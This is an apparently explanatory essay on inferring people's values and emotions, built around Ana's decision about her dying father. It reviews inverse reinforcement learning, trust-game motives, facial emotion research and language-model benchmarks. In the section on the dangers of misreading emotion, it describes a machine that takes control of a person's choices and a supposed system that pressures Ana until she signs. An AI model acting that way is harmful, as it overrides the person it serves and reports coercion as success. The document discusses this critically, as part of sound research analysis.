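The three explanations in the table are about as simple as an explanation can be. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate Ana's behaviour, and these add only a few lines to that. A realistic explanation would probably be longer because it would have to describe her biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they label this a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program.

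Watching Ana for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Observers can resolve other ambiguities with more varied evidence, as the experimenter did by changing the price in the trust game, but that worked only because the experimenter had assumed the logistic rule.

The best reply is that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what behaviour is roughly sensible. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. An engineer might assume, for example, that people rarely aim at their own misery, which rules out the perverse Ana.

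An assumption like this can be wrong, and it will usually be too simple. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that researchers will never fully remove the ambiguity or the errors in their models of human behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains, so they study how wrong a model can be before its conclusions about people's goals become unreliable. They also cite experiments in which a poor model of behaviour led to large errors about people's goals, and a better model reduced them. Engineers therefore have a good reason to publish their assumptions, so that others can find the bad ones.

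### Three readings of Ana's refusal

Some explanations of Ana's refusal are much harder to dismiss than the perverse one. She may have wanted to be with her father more than she wanted the post, in which case her refusal reflects what she values. Or she may have wanted to go and believed her father and brother would manage, but panicked each time she opened the contract. In that case, her refusal reflects a compulsion she would rather be rid of. Or leaving may have been something she could not do, so she never compared the two options.

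Ana's values are part of her reward function, while a compulsion is part of her planner. A limit changes the options she has, and an observer can also be wrong about those options. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that such a mistake can have catastrophic effects on what the observer infers.

Each reading calls for different advice. If Ana's refusal shows a value, a good adviser helps her stay. If it shows a compulsion, the adviser might help her go, perhaps by suggesting a short trial visit. If it shows a limit, the adviser looks for a way round it, such as asking the employer whether she could work partly from home.

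Wrongly reading an emotion as a compulsion is the most dangerous error, because it gives a system grounds to overrule the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to maximise an irrational person's supposed goals can do better by taking control of that person's choices. A system that wrongly inferred that Ana wanted the money and was only panicking might pressure her until she signed, and record this as a success.

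The adviser could ask Ana whether she endorses her dread, for example by asking whether she would take a pill that removed it and left everything else unchanged. If she would refuse the pill, the dread probably expresses something she values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in 1971 between two kinds of drug addict who both take the drug, one who hates his addiction and one who is glad of it.

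Her answer would be useful but not conclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In one study they cite, psychologists argued with participants about which choice between gambles was rational, and some participants changed their minds. Philosophers have proposed that people adjust their judgments and principles until the two fit together, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this proposal underdefined and disputed. Ana may also defend her dread because she thinks a good daughter should feel it. An adviser could ask her again on another day, in different words, and trust her answer more if it stays the same.

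### A strict limit and a very high cost

If nobody offers Ana enough money to leave her father, her refusals can look exactly the same whether she would leave for a larger sum or has a strict limit and would not leave for any sum. Suppose she values staying with him at $600,000 and chooses by the logistic rule with a λ of 0.01 per thousand dollars. The probability that she would accept an extra $100,000 to leave is then only 0.7%, compared with zero if she had a strict limit. Even a hundred refusals of this offer would only about double the odds in favour of a strict limit.

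A much larger offer would reveal more. If leaving cost Ana $600,000, she would accept an extra $1 million about 98% of the time, so one refusal would multiply the odds in favour of a limit, relative to that cost, by about 56. But she might also refuse if leaving cost her $2 million, so no series of refusals can prove that a limit is strict, although freely accepting even once would show that it isn't.

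Money may also be the wrong thing to vary. A woman who refuses every salary might leave her father the same day if her child needed an operation abroad. An adviser who had varied only the salary would not have learned that her refusal was about leaving him for money.

Nobody will offer Ana a million dollars to find out, and although her adviser can ask what she would do, she loses nothing by refusing an imaginary offer. This hardly matters for the decision she faced, because a limit and a cost of $600,000 both imply that she should stay. It matters when a system learns from low-stakes choices and then advises on high-stakes ones. A system that had learned "never leave a dying parent" from job offers would give terrible advice to the mother of that child.

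### Two motives behind one behaviour

Different motives can also lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a hand of poker and could have either of two opposite goals in that hand. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that his cards are weak. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are strong.

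In an ordinary trust game, a trustee who returns half could be motivated by guilt or by fairness. Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated the two motives by giving the trustee information the investor lacked.

In their game, an investor has 10 tokens and can send any number of them to the trustee. The investor believes that the experimenter always multiplies the tokens by four. In fact, the multiplier is four in half of the rounds, two in a quarter and six in a quarter. The trustee knows the true multiplier and also knows what the investor believes. Suppose the investor sends all 10 tokens. The investor thinks the trustee now has 40, and the researchers assumed that investors expect half of that back. Each motive then predicts how many tokens the trustee will return:

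| Motive | Trustee has 20 | Trustee has 40 | Trustee has 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding guilt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Avoiding unequal shares | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moral opportunists either split the tokens evenly or return what the investor expects, whichever costs them less. They split evenly when there are fewer tokens than the investor thinks, and return only what the investor expects when there are more.

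Van Baar and colleagues fitted a model to the choices of each of 57 students and classified 24 as averse to inequity, 21 as moral opportunists, 7 as greedy and 5 as averse to guilt. A repeat with 102 people gave a similar mixture. So most people who return half in an ordinary trust game may not be avoiding guilt, and anyone who fitted the guilt formula to that game would credit many of them with a motive they don't have.

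The students played in a brain scanner, and the first three groups showed different patterns of brain activity even with a multiplier of four, where their motives predict the same choice. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, brain activity was closer to the guilt-averse players' when the multiplier was six and to the inequity-averse players' when it was two. These results support the idea that the groups made the same choice for different reasons, although a pattern shared by only five guilt-averse players is weak evidence about guilt. It is also unclear how much guilt those five felt. The four groups didn't differ in their general tendency to feel guilty, so the guilt-averse players may have cared about meeting expectations without being unusually prone to guilt. With such a small group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

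Varying the stakes in the game can also rule out an explanation. When the multiplier is two, a guilt-averse trustee must give up every token to meet the investor's expectation, so some opportunists might be guilt-averse people who found this too expensive. Van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, had the same people play again with multipliers of four, six and eight, which put less financial pressure on them. Only 2.1% of the opportunists switched to guilt aversion, so the cost doesn't seem to explain their behaviour.

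The 2020 study also asked 129 participants how important several possible strategies had been to them, and the answers largely matched the motives the model had inferred. Players classified as averse to inequity gave the most weight to splitting evenly, and those classified as greedy to keeping tokens. Guilt-averse players put more weight on the investor's expectations than the opportunists did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An adviser could likewise ask Ana what she was thinking when she refused, and would probably learn more from that than from another year of watching her.

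### What a face can show

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and challenged the common belief that people's faces reveal feelings their choices don't. It concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. So if Ana looks frightened when she talks about leaving, her expression alone doesn't establish that fear keeps her at home.

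In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures. By either estimate, a system that looked for scowls would miss most anger.

It would also infer anger where there was none, because people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose a camera records a man at 1,000 moments. He is angry at 50 of them and scowls at 15 of those. He also scowls at 10% of the other 950 moments, or 95 times. He is angry during only 14% of the 110 scowls. If he scowled at 1% of the other moments instead, the figure would be about 61%. A sign is therefore useful only if it is also rare when the emotion is absent, a property that researchers call specificity.

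*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) tested both properties with 604 photographs. Each showed an actor responding to a detailed scenario, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his motorcycle. Volunteers rated the emotions in the written scenarios, and experts coded the muscle movements in the actors' faces. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific. The actors were posing, and a still photograph loses the timing of an expression, so real faces may be more or less informative than these. The 13 emotions also did not include guilt, grief or love, which matter most in Ana's case.

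*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives more support to reading emotions from faces. It analysed 45,231 videos of reactions from participants in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Results may differ elsewhere, since *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Facial expressions can be related to feelings across thousands of videos even if one expression on one occasion is weak evidence of what a person feels.

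Researchers have tried to improve on this by adding context. Han, Yau and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models*, used 100 short clips of people learning the result of a game much like "Split or Steal". Observers who saw only the faces mostly reported joy, even in players whose partner had just taken everything. A majority of these observers agreed on one emotion in 80% of the clips of exploited players. Among observers who also knew the result, a majority agreed in only 24% of those clips, and they divided mainly between surprise and joy.

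Han and colleagues combined the two kinds of information with a formula:

P(emotion | face and situation) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | situation) / P(emotion)

The last term is how common the emotion is in general. Suppose joy and anger are the only options and are equally common. If the face indicates an 80% chance of joy and the situation an 80% chance of anger, the estimate is 50% for each. The best version of the system, which used a language model to assess the situation, predicted observers' judgments about as well as the same formula did with human ratings.

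However, observers don't always give the face and the situation equal weight. Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, found that when a face was very expressive, 82% of the judgments made with context were closer to what people saw in the face alone than to what the situation suggested. When the face moved little, the two counted about equally. A system trained to match such observers would learn to weight dramatic faces heavily, and would probably underestimate the grief of a daughter who grieves quietly.

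Both of these studies, like Houlihan and colleagues' model, predict what observers think a person feels. To learn what the person actually feels, a researcher has to ask them. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgments made with context matched people's own reports better than judgments from faces alone, so context probably helps.

European Union lawmakers have acted on similar doubts. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, part of the EU AI Act, refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. It notes that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. Biometric data includes measurements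 of the face, so these doubts apply less directly to a system that only reads what Ana has written.

### Whether a feeling is evidence or bias

Even if an adviser learned exactly what Ana felt, it wouldn't follow that she should act on that feeling. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right for emotions.

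Christine Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions, which implies that Ana may rely on her dread unless she finds reason to doubt it. Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), gives emotions a smaller role. Someone who sees a red cup needs no further reason to think it is red, but someone who fears a dog should ask what makes it dangerous. Brady thinks emotions are valuable because they hold our attention on something and prompt us to look for those reasons. Ana's dread might lead her to notice that her father says "go" in the daytime but calls her, frightened, at night.

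Peter Singer and Joshua Greene are more suspicious. Greene studied people's reactions to a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In brain scans, dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that evolution explains the difference, because for most of human history people could only kill each other at close range. He thinks the method of killing has no moral importance in itself, so our reluctance to push the man deserves no weight. He might similarly say that evolution would have given Ana a strong attachment to her father whether or not his suffering matters more than a stranger's.

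Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans and the evolutionary story contribute little to this argument. To dismiss the feeling about the footbridge, Singer has to judge that pushing a man and diverting the trolley are morally alike, and that judgment doesn't come from neuroscience. Evolution presumably also shaped people's belief that pain is bad, a conviction Singer wants to keep.

Greene has suggested a more discriminating test. He compares emotional reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in the conditions they were designed for. He thinks people should trust these reactions where evolution, culture or their own experience has had a chance to correct them, and reason more deliberately about unfamiliar problems. Ana's dread does fairly well by this test, because people have always lost parents and many have learned what they later regretted. Her feelings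 about unfamiliar parts of the choice, such as whether daily video calls could replace visits, deserve less trust.

An adviser could also check whether Ana's dread responds to facts. If it fades when she learns that her brother will sleep at the house, it was probably about her father being alone. If nothing she learns about his care changes it, it may have little to do with his needs. That wouldn't make the dread a mistake, because she may want to be there for her own sake. Whether that is a good enough reason to give up the post is a moral question, and a designer who builds an answer into a system should state it.

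### People who have adapted to hardship

Weak feelings can also mislead an observer. Suppose Ana's brother has looked after their father for five years. He has given up his evenings, his savings and any thought of moving away, but when people ask how he is, he says he's fine and seems to mean it. A system that measured hardship by distress would infer that he could easily take on more.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty or subjection often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so it is hard to tell from their satisfaction how badly off they are. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Very few of the widows did, although they were generally more deprived.

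Adaptation also affects how guilty other people feel. If Ana's brother no longer expects any help, she can't disappoint him, so Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula predicts that she will feel no guilt about leaving him with all the work. A system built on that formula will therefore protect him less as he learns to expect less.

Asking the brother how he feels doesn't help much here, because his answer has adapted too. It would be better to ask about particulars, such as how much he sleeps and when he last had a day to himself. The family could also arrange a month of paid care and then ask him again, when he has something to compare his life with. He might still prefer to look after his father. Many disabled people report good lives and resent outsiders who insist they must be suffering. A system that corrected every cheerful answer would insult people who mean what they say. A designer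 has to decide whether to count the brother's lost sleep when he doesn't complain about it, and the brother should be able to find out the decision.

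## How well do language models predict feelings, and how much weight do they give them?

A language model could predict exactly how guilty Ana would feel abroad and still advise her badly by giving that guilt too much or too little weight. Researchers test prediction by comparing a model's answers with an answer key. They test weight separately, by varying or measuring the feelings in a situation and checking how closely the model's choices follow them. Models do well on most tests of prediction. The evidence about weight is more mixed, and much of it comes from models that companies have since replaced.

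### Scores on emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists use tests with right and wrong answers to measure what people know about emotions. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

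In three of the five tests, the test-taker has to choose what to do about a feeling. For example, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. The options include listening to him at the risk of being late, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and offering to talk another day. A high score on these tests requires some practical knowledge as well as the ability to name emotions.

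The human scores came mostly from students and online workers, so they may not represent adults in general. The questions are also available online, and some may have been in the models' training data. In a second experiment, Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions for all five tests and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. The two versions were about equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46. This partly addresses the concern about training data, because a model that had only memorised the old questions probably couldn't have written new ones that worked this well.

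These tests score a model on how well it agrees with experts or with a theory. Experts chose the correct answers for one of the tests. The answer about Alfonso came from appraisal theory, and the answer about the crying colleague came from a theory of conflict management. Alfonso is fictional, so the answer can't be checked against what he felt. If a test asked about a daughter who turns down a job to stay with her dying father, the real Ana might not feel what the answer key says.

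### Agreeing with the average person

An earlier study, *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), compared models with ordinary people instead of experts. It asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer a person's emotion from what had happened and how the person had appraised it. The models agreed with participants about as often as the participants agreed with each other. The study also reversed the task, asking models and participants to infer what had happened from the person's emotion and appraisals. In one set of stories, which varied how safe and how expected an event was, Claude agreed with participants about the outcome 89% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 76% of the time.

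A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without any special insight, by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 80% of people think a character feels fear and 20% think she feels surprise. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always answers "fear" will agree with a random person 80% of the time.

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) reports similar results. GPT-4 was better than human participants at identifying the emotion that researchers had intended a story to convey, and its ratings followed appraisal theory more closely than individual people's did. Grouping the stories by their ratings produced 20 groups for GPT-4 and only 12 for people. GPT-4's tidier ratings help it match the intended answers, but they may not help in Ana's case.

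Models have done worse at inferring the cause of a feeling in a less familiar setting. Yeo and Jaidka told models what a player in "Split or Steal" or a similar dilemma had felt, and asked how the game had ended. The models sensibly linked anger and regret with players who had cooperated and been betrayed. But they rarely chose the ending in which both players defected, although it is just as bad for the player. Stronger models may no longer have this problem.

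*CAREBench* (2026) is closer to Ana's case because its answer key comes from the people who lived through the events. Each person wrote about an experience and answered questions about how they appraised it. Six models and a human stranger then answered the same questions from the story alone, and two evaluators compared their answers for 100 stories. The models' answers matched the writer's more consistently than the stranger's did on all five kinds of appraisal. The gap was largest on whether the event mattered to the writer and whether it helped or hindered what the writer wanted.

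The evaluators also picked the best of the seven answers to each question. The stranger did best on how much control the writer had and how certain the writer was about events, while Claude did best on who was responsible. This result is harder to interpret because models that gave similar good answers would have split the vote. The stranger could then have won with a distinctive answer that was no better than any of theirs.

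*CAREBench* is good evidence that recent models can infer something about how a particular person saw an event. But it compared the models with strangers who had read one story, and such readers are easy to beat. It didn't compare the models with anyone like Ana's brother, who has known her all her life. The people who wrote the stories also probably chose details that explained their feelings, so the results are weaker evidence about people who find it hard to write about what they feel.

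### Paying to punish unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a feeling counts when a model makes a choice, which none of these scores measures. In its game, one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or in the first player's favour (from 16:14 to 20:10). An observer with 10 points can punish an unfair split by giving up a number of points set in advance, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's points to zero. The observer gains no points by punishing, so a willingness to give up points suggests that the unfairness matters to them.

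Before choosing, each observer reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100, and how aroused they felt. The main experiment had 1,017 adults, who each played 60 rounds, and 1,017 copies of each of four models, for a total of 4,068 model agents. A second experiment added 142 adults, bringing the number of human participants to 1,159.

People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule. They punished far more often at 16:14 than at 15:15, but greater unfairness made little further difference. The models also punished more often overall. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini, an OpenAI model built to reason before answering, as for people. If people punished a certain split 40% of the time, o3-mini would punish it about 89% of the time.

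| Observer | Correlation between pleasant feeling and punishing | Effect of feelings on punishing | Effect of cost on punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The correlations cover only unfair splits and allow for differences in cost. A correlation of −1 would mean that punishing always went with feeling worse. The last two columns show estimates of how strongly each factor pushed towards punishment (positive) or away from it (negative), based on a separate program that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the decisions.

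The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that two quantities have in common, is 53% for o3-mini and under 4% for people. Cost affected people more than their reported feelings did, while reported feelings affected o3-mini more than twice as much as cost did. A high cost also weakened the influence of feelings on people but strengthened it in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. If a model weighed Ana's dread in this way, a higher salary would change its advice less than it would change most people's.

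These figures have three limitations. People reported their feelings by clicking on a grid, and careless clicks would weaken the correlation, so feelings may guide people more than −0.19 suggests. The correlations also don't account for how unfair each split was, and unfairness might have made the reported feelings worse and separately made punishment more likely. Finally, a point was worth only 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost a person less than 0.1 yuan, and the models lost nothing because their cost was only a number in the prompt.

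Liu and colleagues then tested whether reporting a feeling affects the decision. Both people and models punished less when they weren't asked to report a feeling. The request affected every model except o3-mini more than it affected people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between emotion and punishment doesn't merely reproduce patterns in the training text.

This conclusion seems too strong. In written text, people who say they are furious often act on it. A model that has learned this pattern would punish more after reporting a very unpleasant feeling, even if nothing in the model resembled anger. Liu and colleagues checked that filling in a grid doesn't itself make observers harsher, by giving some participants a maths problem on the same grid, but they only did this with people. Their experiment shows that asking a model about its feelings changes its choices, but finding out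 whether the model contains anything that works like an emotion would require looking inside it.

The four models were released between January 2024 and May 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The four also differed widely. GPT-3.5, the oldest, punished more when punishing cost more, and it was the least like people overall. The two reasoning models were the most like people, although they relied heavily on reported feelings. Current models may therefore weigh feelings and costs differently.

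### Adding one emotion to a moral question

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) is a simpler study of newer models. Saim and Jiang took short descriptions of moral situations and made two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For a situation in which a person buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, the new versions begin "Feeling joy" and "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7. The main set had 4,678 situations about which people's moral views differ.

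A second set contained claims in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable for a woman to expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, but unreasonable for her to expect it because she cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether the reasonable ones still got higher ratings on average. The order would reverse if, for example, the emotion lowered the reasonable claims' average from 5.5 to 4.0 and raised the unreasonable claims' average from 3.0 to 4.5.

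| Rater | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion | Orders reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
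| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | – |

The reversals are clearer mistakes than the changes in rating. Every claim in a group received the same emotion, so the emotion gave no reason to rank the unreasonable claims first. A change in a single rating can be justified, because an emotion is often relevant to judging the act. In some of the new versions, a person acted "out of" an emotion, which makes the emotion a motive, and people reasonably judge an act done out of compassion differently from the same act done out of disgust.

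If Ana had gone abroad and written that she felt relief at leaving, many readers would have judged her more harshly than if she had written that she felt remorse. Remorse generally raised the models' ratings and relief often lowered them, even though remorse is a negative emotion and relief a positive one. All four human raters also gave higher ratings when the person felt remorse.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic changes they found in models. The evidence for this is thin, because the four people rated only 100 situations and disagreed with each other. When a negative emotion was present, one lowered the ratings by 0.26 on average, while another raised them by 0.85. The average changes for people were about as large as those for GPT-5.1. With positive emotions, GPT-5.1 moved in the same direction as people and by slightly less. The study gives good evidence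 that some small models react much more strongly than people do, but not that the best models do.

The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect, because asking the models to consider how much the added emotion changed acceptability suggests that it should. Some orders might have reversed after any change of wording. Adding a neutral phrase, such as "On Tuesday", would show how many reversals were due to emotion.

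Larger models are harder to sway with emotional wording, but that isn't always good. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1 handles emotions well or fails to take them into account. If a model gave Ana the same advice however she felt, nobody could manipulate it by adding an emotional word, but it might also ignore the best evidence it had about what mattered to her.

### Emotions that people leave unstated

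An earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), seems to find the opposite problem. It used 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Seven models each gave a verdict on every post and explained it in a paragraph. The researchers compared these verdicts and explanations with the verdicts and comments of Reddit users.

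In one post, a woman describes how her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to buy an emergency contraceptive from a shop. It was locked away, so buying it meant asking an employee. The woman refused because she thought her sister should learn to talk to people. The most popular reply blamed her severely, because an unwanted pregnancy could change her sister's life. The seven models gave four different verdicts between them, and mostly treated the request as an ordinary chance to practise facing a fear. Claude Haiku even described the refusal as caring.

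Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post partly because it produced so much disagreement, so it isn't typical. They also trained a classifier to detect six moral themes in all the explanations. The models mentioned feelings less often than Reddit users did, and less often than feelings came up in the posts. The models also underused relational obligation, which is what people owe to family, friends and others close to them. Ana's decision depends on both feelings and relational obligation.

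When its explanation did mention feelings, Claude Haiku was up to nearly 30% less likely to clear the person who had written the post. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Reddit users showed the same tendency. This doesn't prove that considering feelings made the verdicts harsher, because feelings probably come up most when the writer has hurt somebody. A model's explanation may also leave out what led to its verdict.

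Saim and Jiang say that models overlook emotional cues in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study but overreact to them in their own. The two results can both be right because the studies test different abilities. The post about the contraceptive never says that the sister is afraid of becoming pregnant, so a reader has to infer it from what the pill is for, whereas Saim and Jiang's study states the emotion outright. A model could easily miss an unstated feeling and give too much weight to a stated one. Liu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since most of their models punished much more readily after being asked to put a feeling into numbers.

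The models also differed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used GPT-4 and weaker models, and *CAREBench* suggests newer ones are better at working out how a person sees an event. To settle the matter, researchers could write two versions of the same post, one that names the feeling and one that gives only the details it arises from. They could then compare how much each version changes the verdicts of current models and of people.

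Until someone does this, Ana has reason to be careful about how she asks for advice. She might write, "I'm terrified that he'll die alone", or only that her father phones her at night. An attentive friend would understand much the same thing from either version, but a model might give her fear far more weight in the first. Her brother, who tells everyone he's fine, would be at a greater disadvantage.

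### Calling a choice hard

A model can also describe a decision as difficult without being any less decisive. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested four models in April 2025 on choices involving sacred values, which people are reluctant to trade for ordinary goods such as money. Sacred values resemble Ana's constraint. The models went through the scenarios 60 times in total and rated how hard each choice was.

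When a choice set a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit, the models rated it as easy and always chose the sacred value. Other choices, which the researchers call tragic trade-offs, set two sacred values against each other. In one, a chief executive can afford either to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution. The models rated these choices as about twice as hard, yet they chose the same side in 52 of 60 trials, favouring workers' safety or, in another scenario, flood protection. People in earlier studies had divided roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues argue that people may place too much trust in a model that reports difficulty but nearly always gives the same answer.

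The worry is reasonable, but agreement between the trials doesn't prove that the reports of difficulty were false. Ana's choice was agonising, and she might make it the same way every time. A person asked the same question 15 times, as each model was, would probably repeat themselves too. The order of the options may also have affected the answers. The favoured options were numbered first, and in choices between two ordinary goods the models picked the first option 26 times and the second only 3 times. Reversing the order would show how much of the apparent certainty came from the models' values.

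### Different people, cultures and new situations

A test that rewards the common answer can hide a model's failures with unusual people, much as good overall scores hid failures in the version of Houlihan and colleagues' model that lacked inverse planning. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing models with the whole spread of human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas. According to Saim and Jiang, who cite the paper, models draw on a narrower set of values than people do, and they match people much less well as people disagree more. A model's advice about Ana's decision is therefore likely to match people's judgments poorly, because thoughtful people disagree about what she owes her father.

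Telling a model more about a person may help. Liu and colleagues gave each model agent in their study the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant, including measures of how strongly that person reacted to injustice and how emotional they were. Agents with these profiles behaved more like the human participants than agents without them did. But resembling a group more closely is easier than predicting what each member will do, and a few questionnaire scores would leave out most of what Ana's brother knows about her.

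It also matters which people researchers compare models with. Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that Reddit users are mostly young, and are more often male, more liberal and better educated than the general population, so a model that agrees with them may simply share that group's outlook. The people in Liu and colleagues' main experiment were Chinese speakers with an average age of 24. Saim and Jiang used only English. These studies compare models with different groups of people, and none shows how a model would do with, for example, an elderly widower in a village in Ghana.

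*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates what is right, what people would do, and what the model itself decides, which an adviser could easily confuse. A model might predict that most daughters would stay and still judge that Ana may go. The study uses English prompts and invented scenarios, and acknowledges that its framing is mostly Western. It also warns against training models to converge on one answer to such dilemmas, because this could suppress differences between relationships and cultures that matter to good moral judgment. For example, what a son owes his father may differ between families.

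Testing a model on new situations is even harder, because it may have seen the answers to old ones. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used posts that, as far as they could tell, were written after their models' training data ended, and left out newer models that had probably seen those posts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* had a language model rewrite each post and then kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. These precautions reduce the risk that a model remembers a verdict, but they don't make the situation unfamiliar, since rewriting a post about a wedding quarrel doesn't change the kind of situation it describes.

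Suppose instead that Ana could go abroad and leave her father with a program that talks to him every evening in her voice. Hardly anyone has done this, so there are few accounts of how it feels, and a model would have to rely on accounts of similar things. It might treat the program like a phone call and predict that Ana would feel less guilty about leaving, or treat it as a way of deceiving a dying man and predict that she would feel much worse. Either prediction could be worded as confidently as the model's advice about an ordinary family visit.

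Ana could ask several models and see whether they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested seven models and found that when more of them gave a verdict, more Reddit users tended to give it too, at least for the two most common verdicts. So if the models disagree, that is a useful sign that people would too. Agreement is weaker evidence when the situation is new, because models trained on similar text may all make the same wrong guess.

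## What do people with and without a feeling show about judging it?

Language models have learned a great deal about guilt and grief from text, but nobody can give a model those feelings and check whether its advice to Ana improves. Injury, illness and inheritance have left some people without part of their emotional life, which some lost as adults and others never had. Researchers can compare their judgments with other people's, and also compare people who have been through a hardship with people who haven't. Most of these comparisons are natural experiments, in which chance, not the researcher, decides who is in each group. The groups are often tiny, and they usually differ in more than one feeling.

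### Patients who keep choosing the bad decks

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area above the eyes, near the midline. Such patients keep average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. The man Papineau mentioned, who couldn't choose between two appointment days, was one of Damasio's patients.

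Damasio explained the patients' trouble with the somatic marker hypothesis, which the survey *Unconscious knowledge* describes as a scientific way of talking about gut feelings. According to the hypothesis, when a choice ends badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily upset that came with the outcome. A similar choice later revives some of that upset, which steers the person away from the bad option. The patients' damage would stop them from learning such links.

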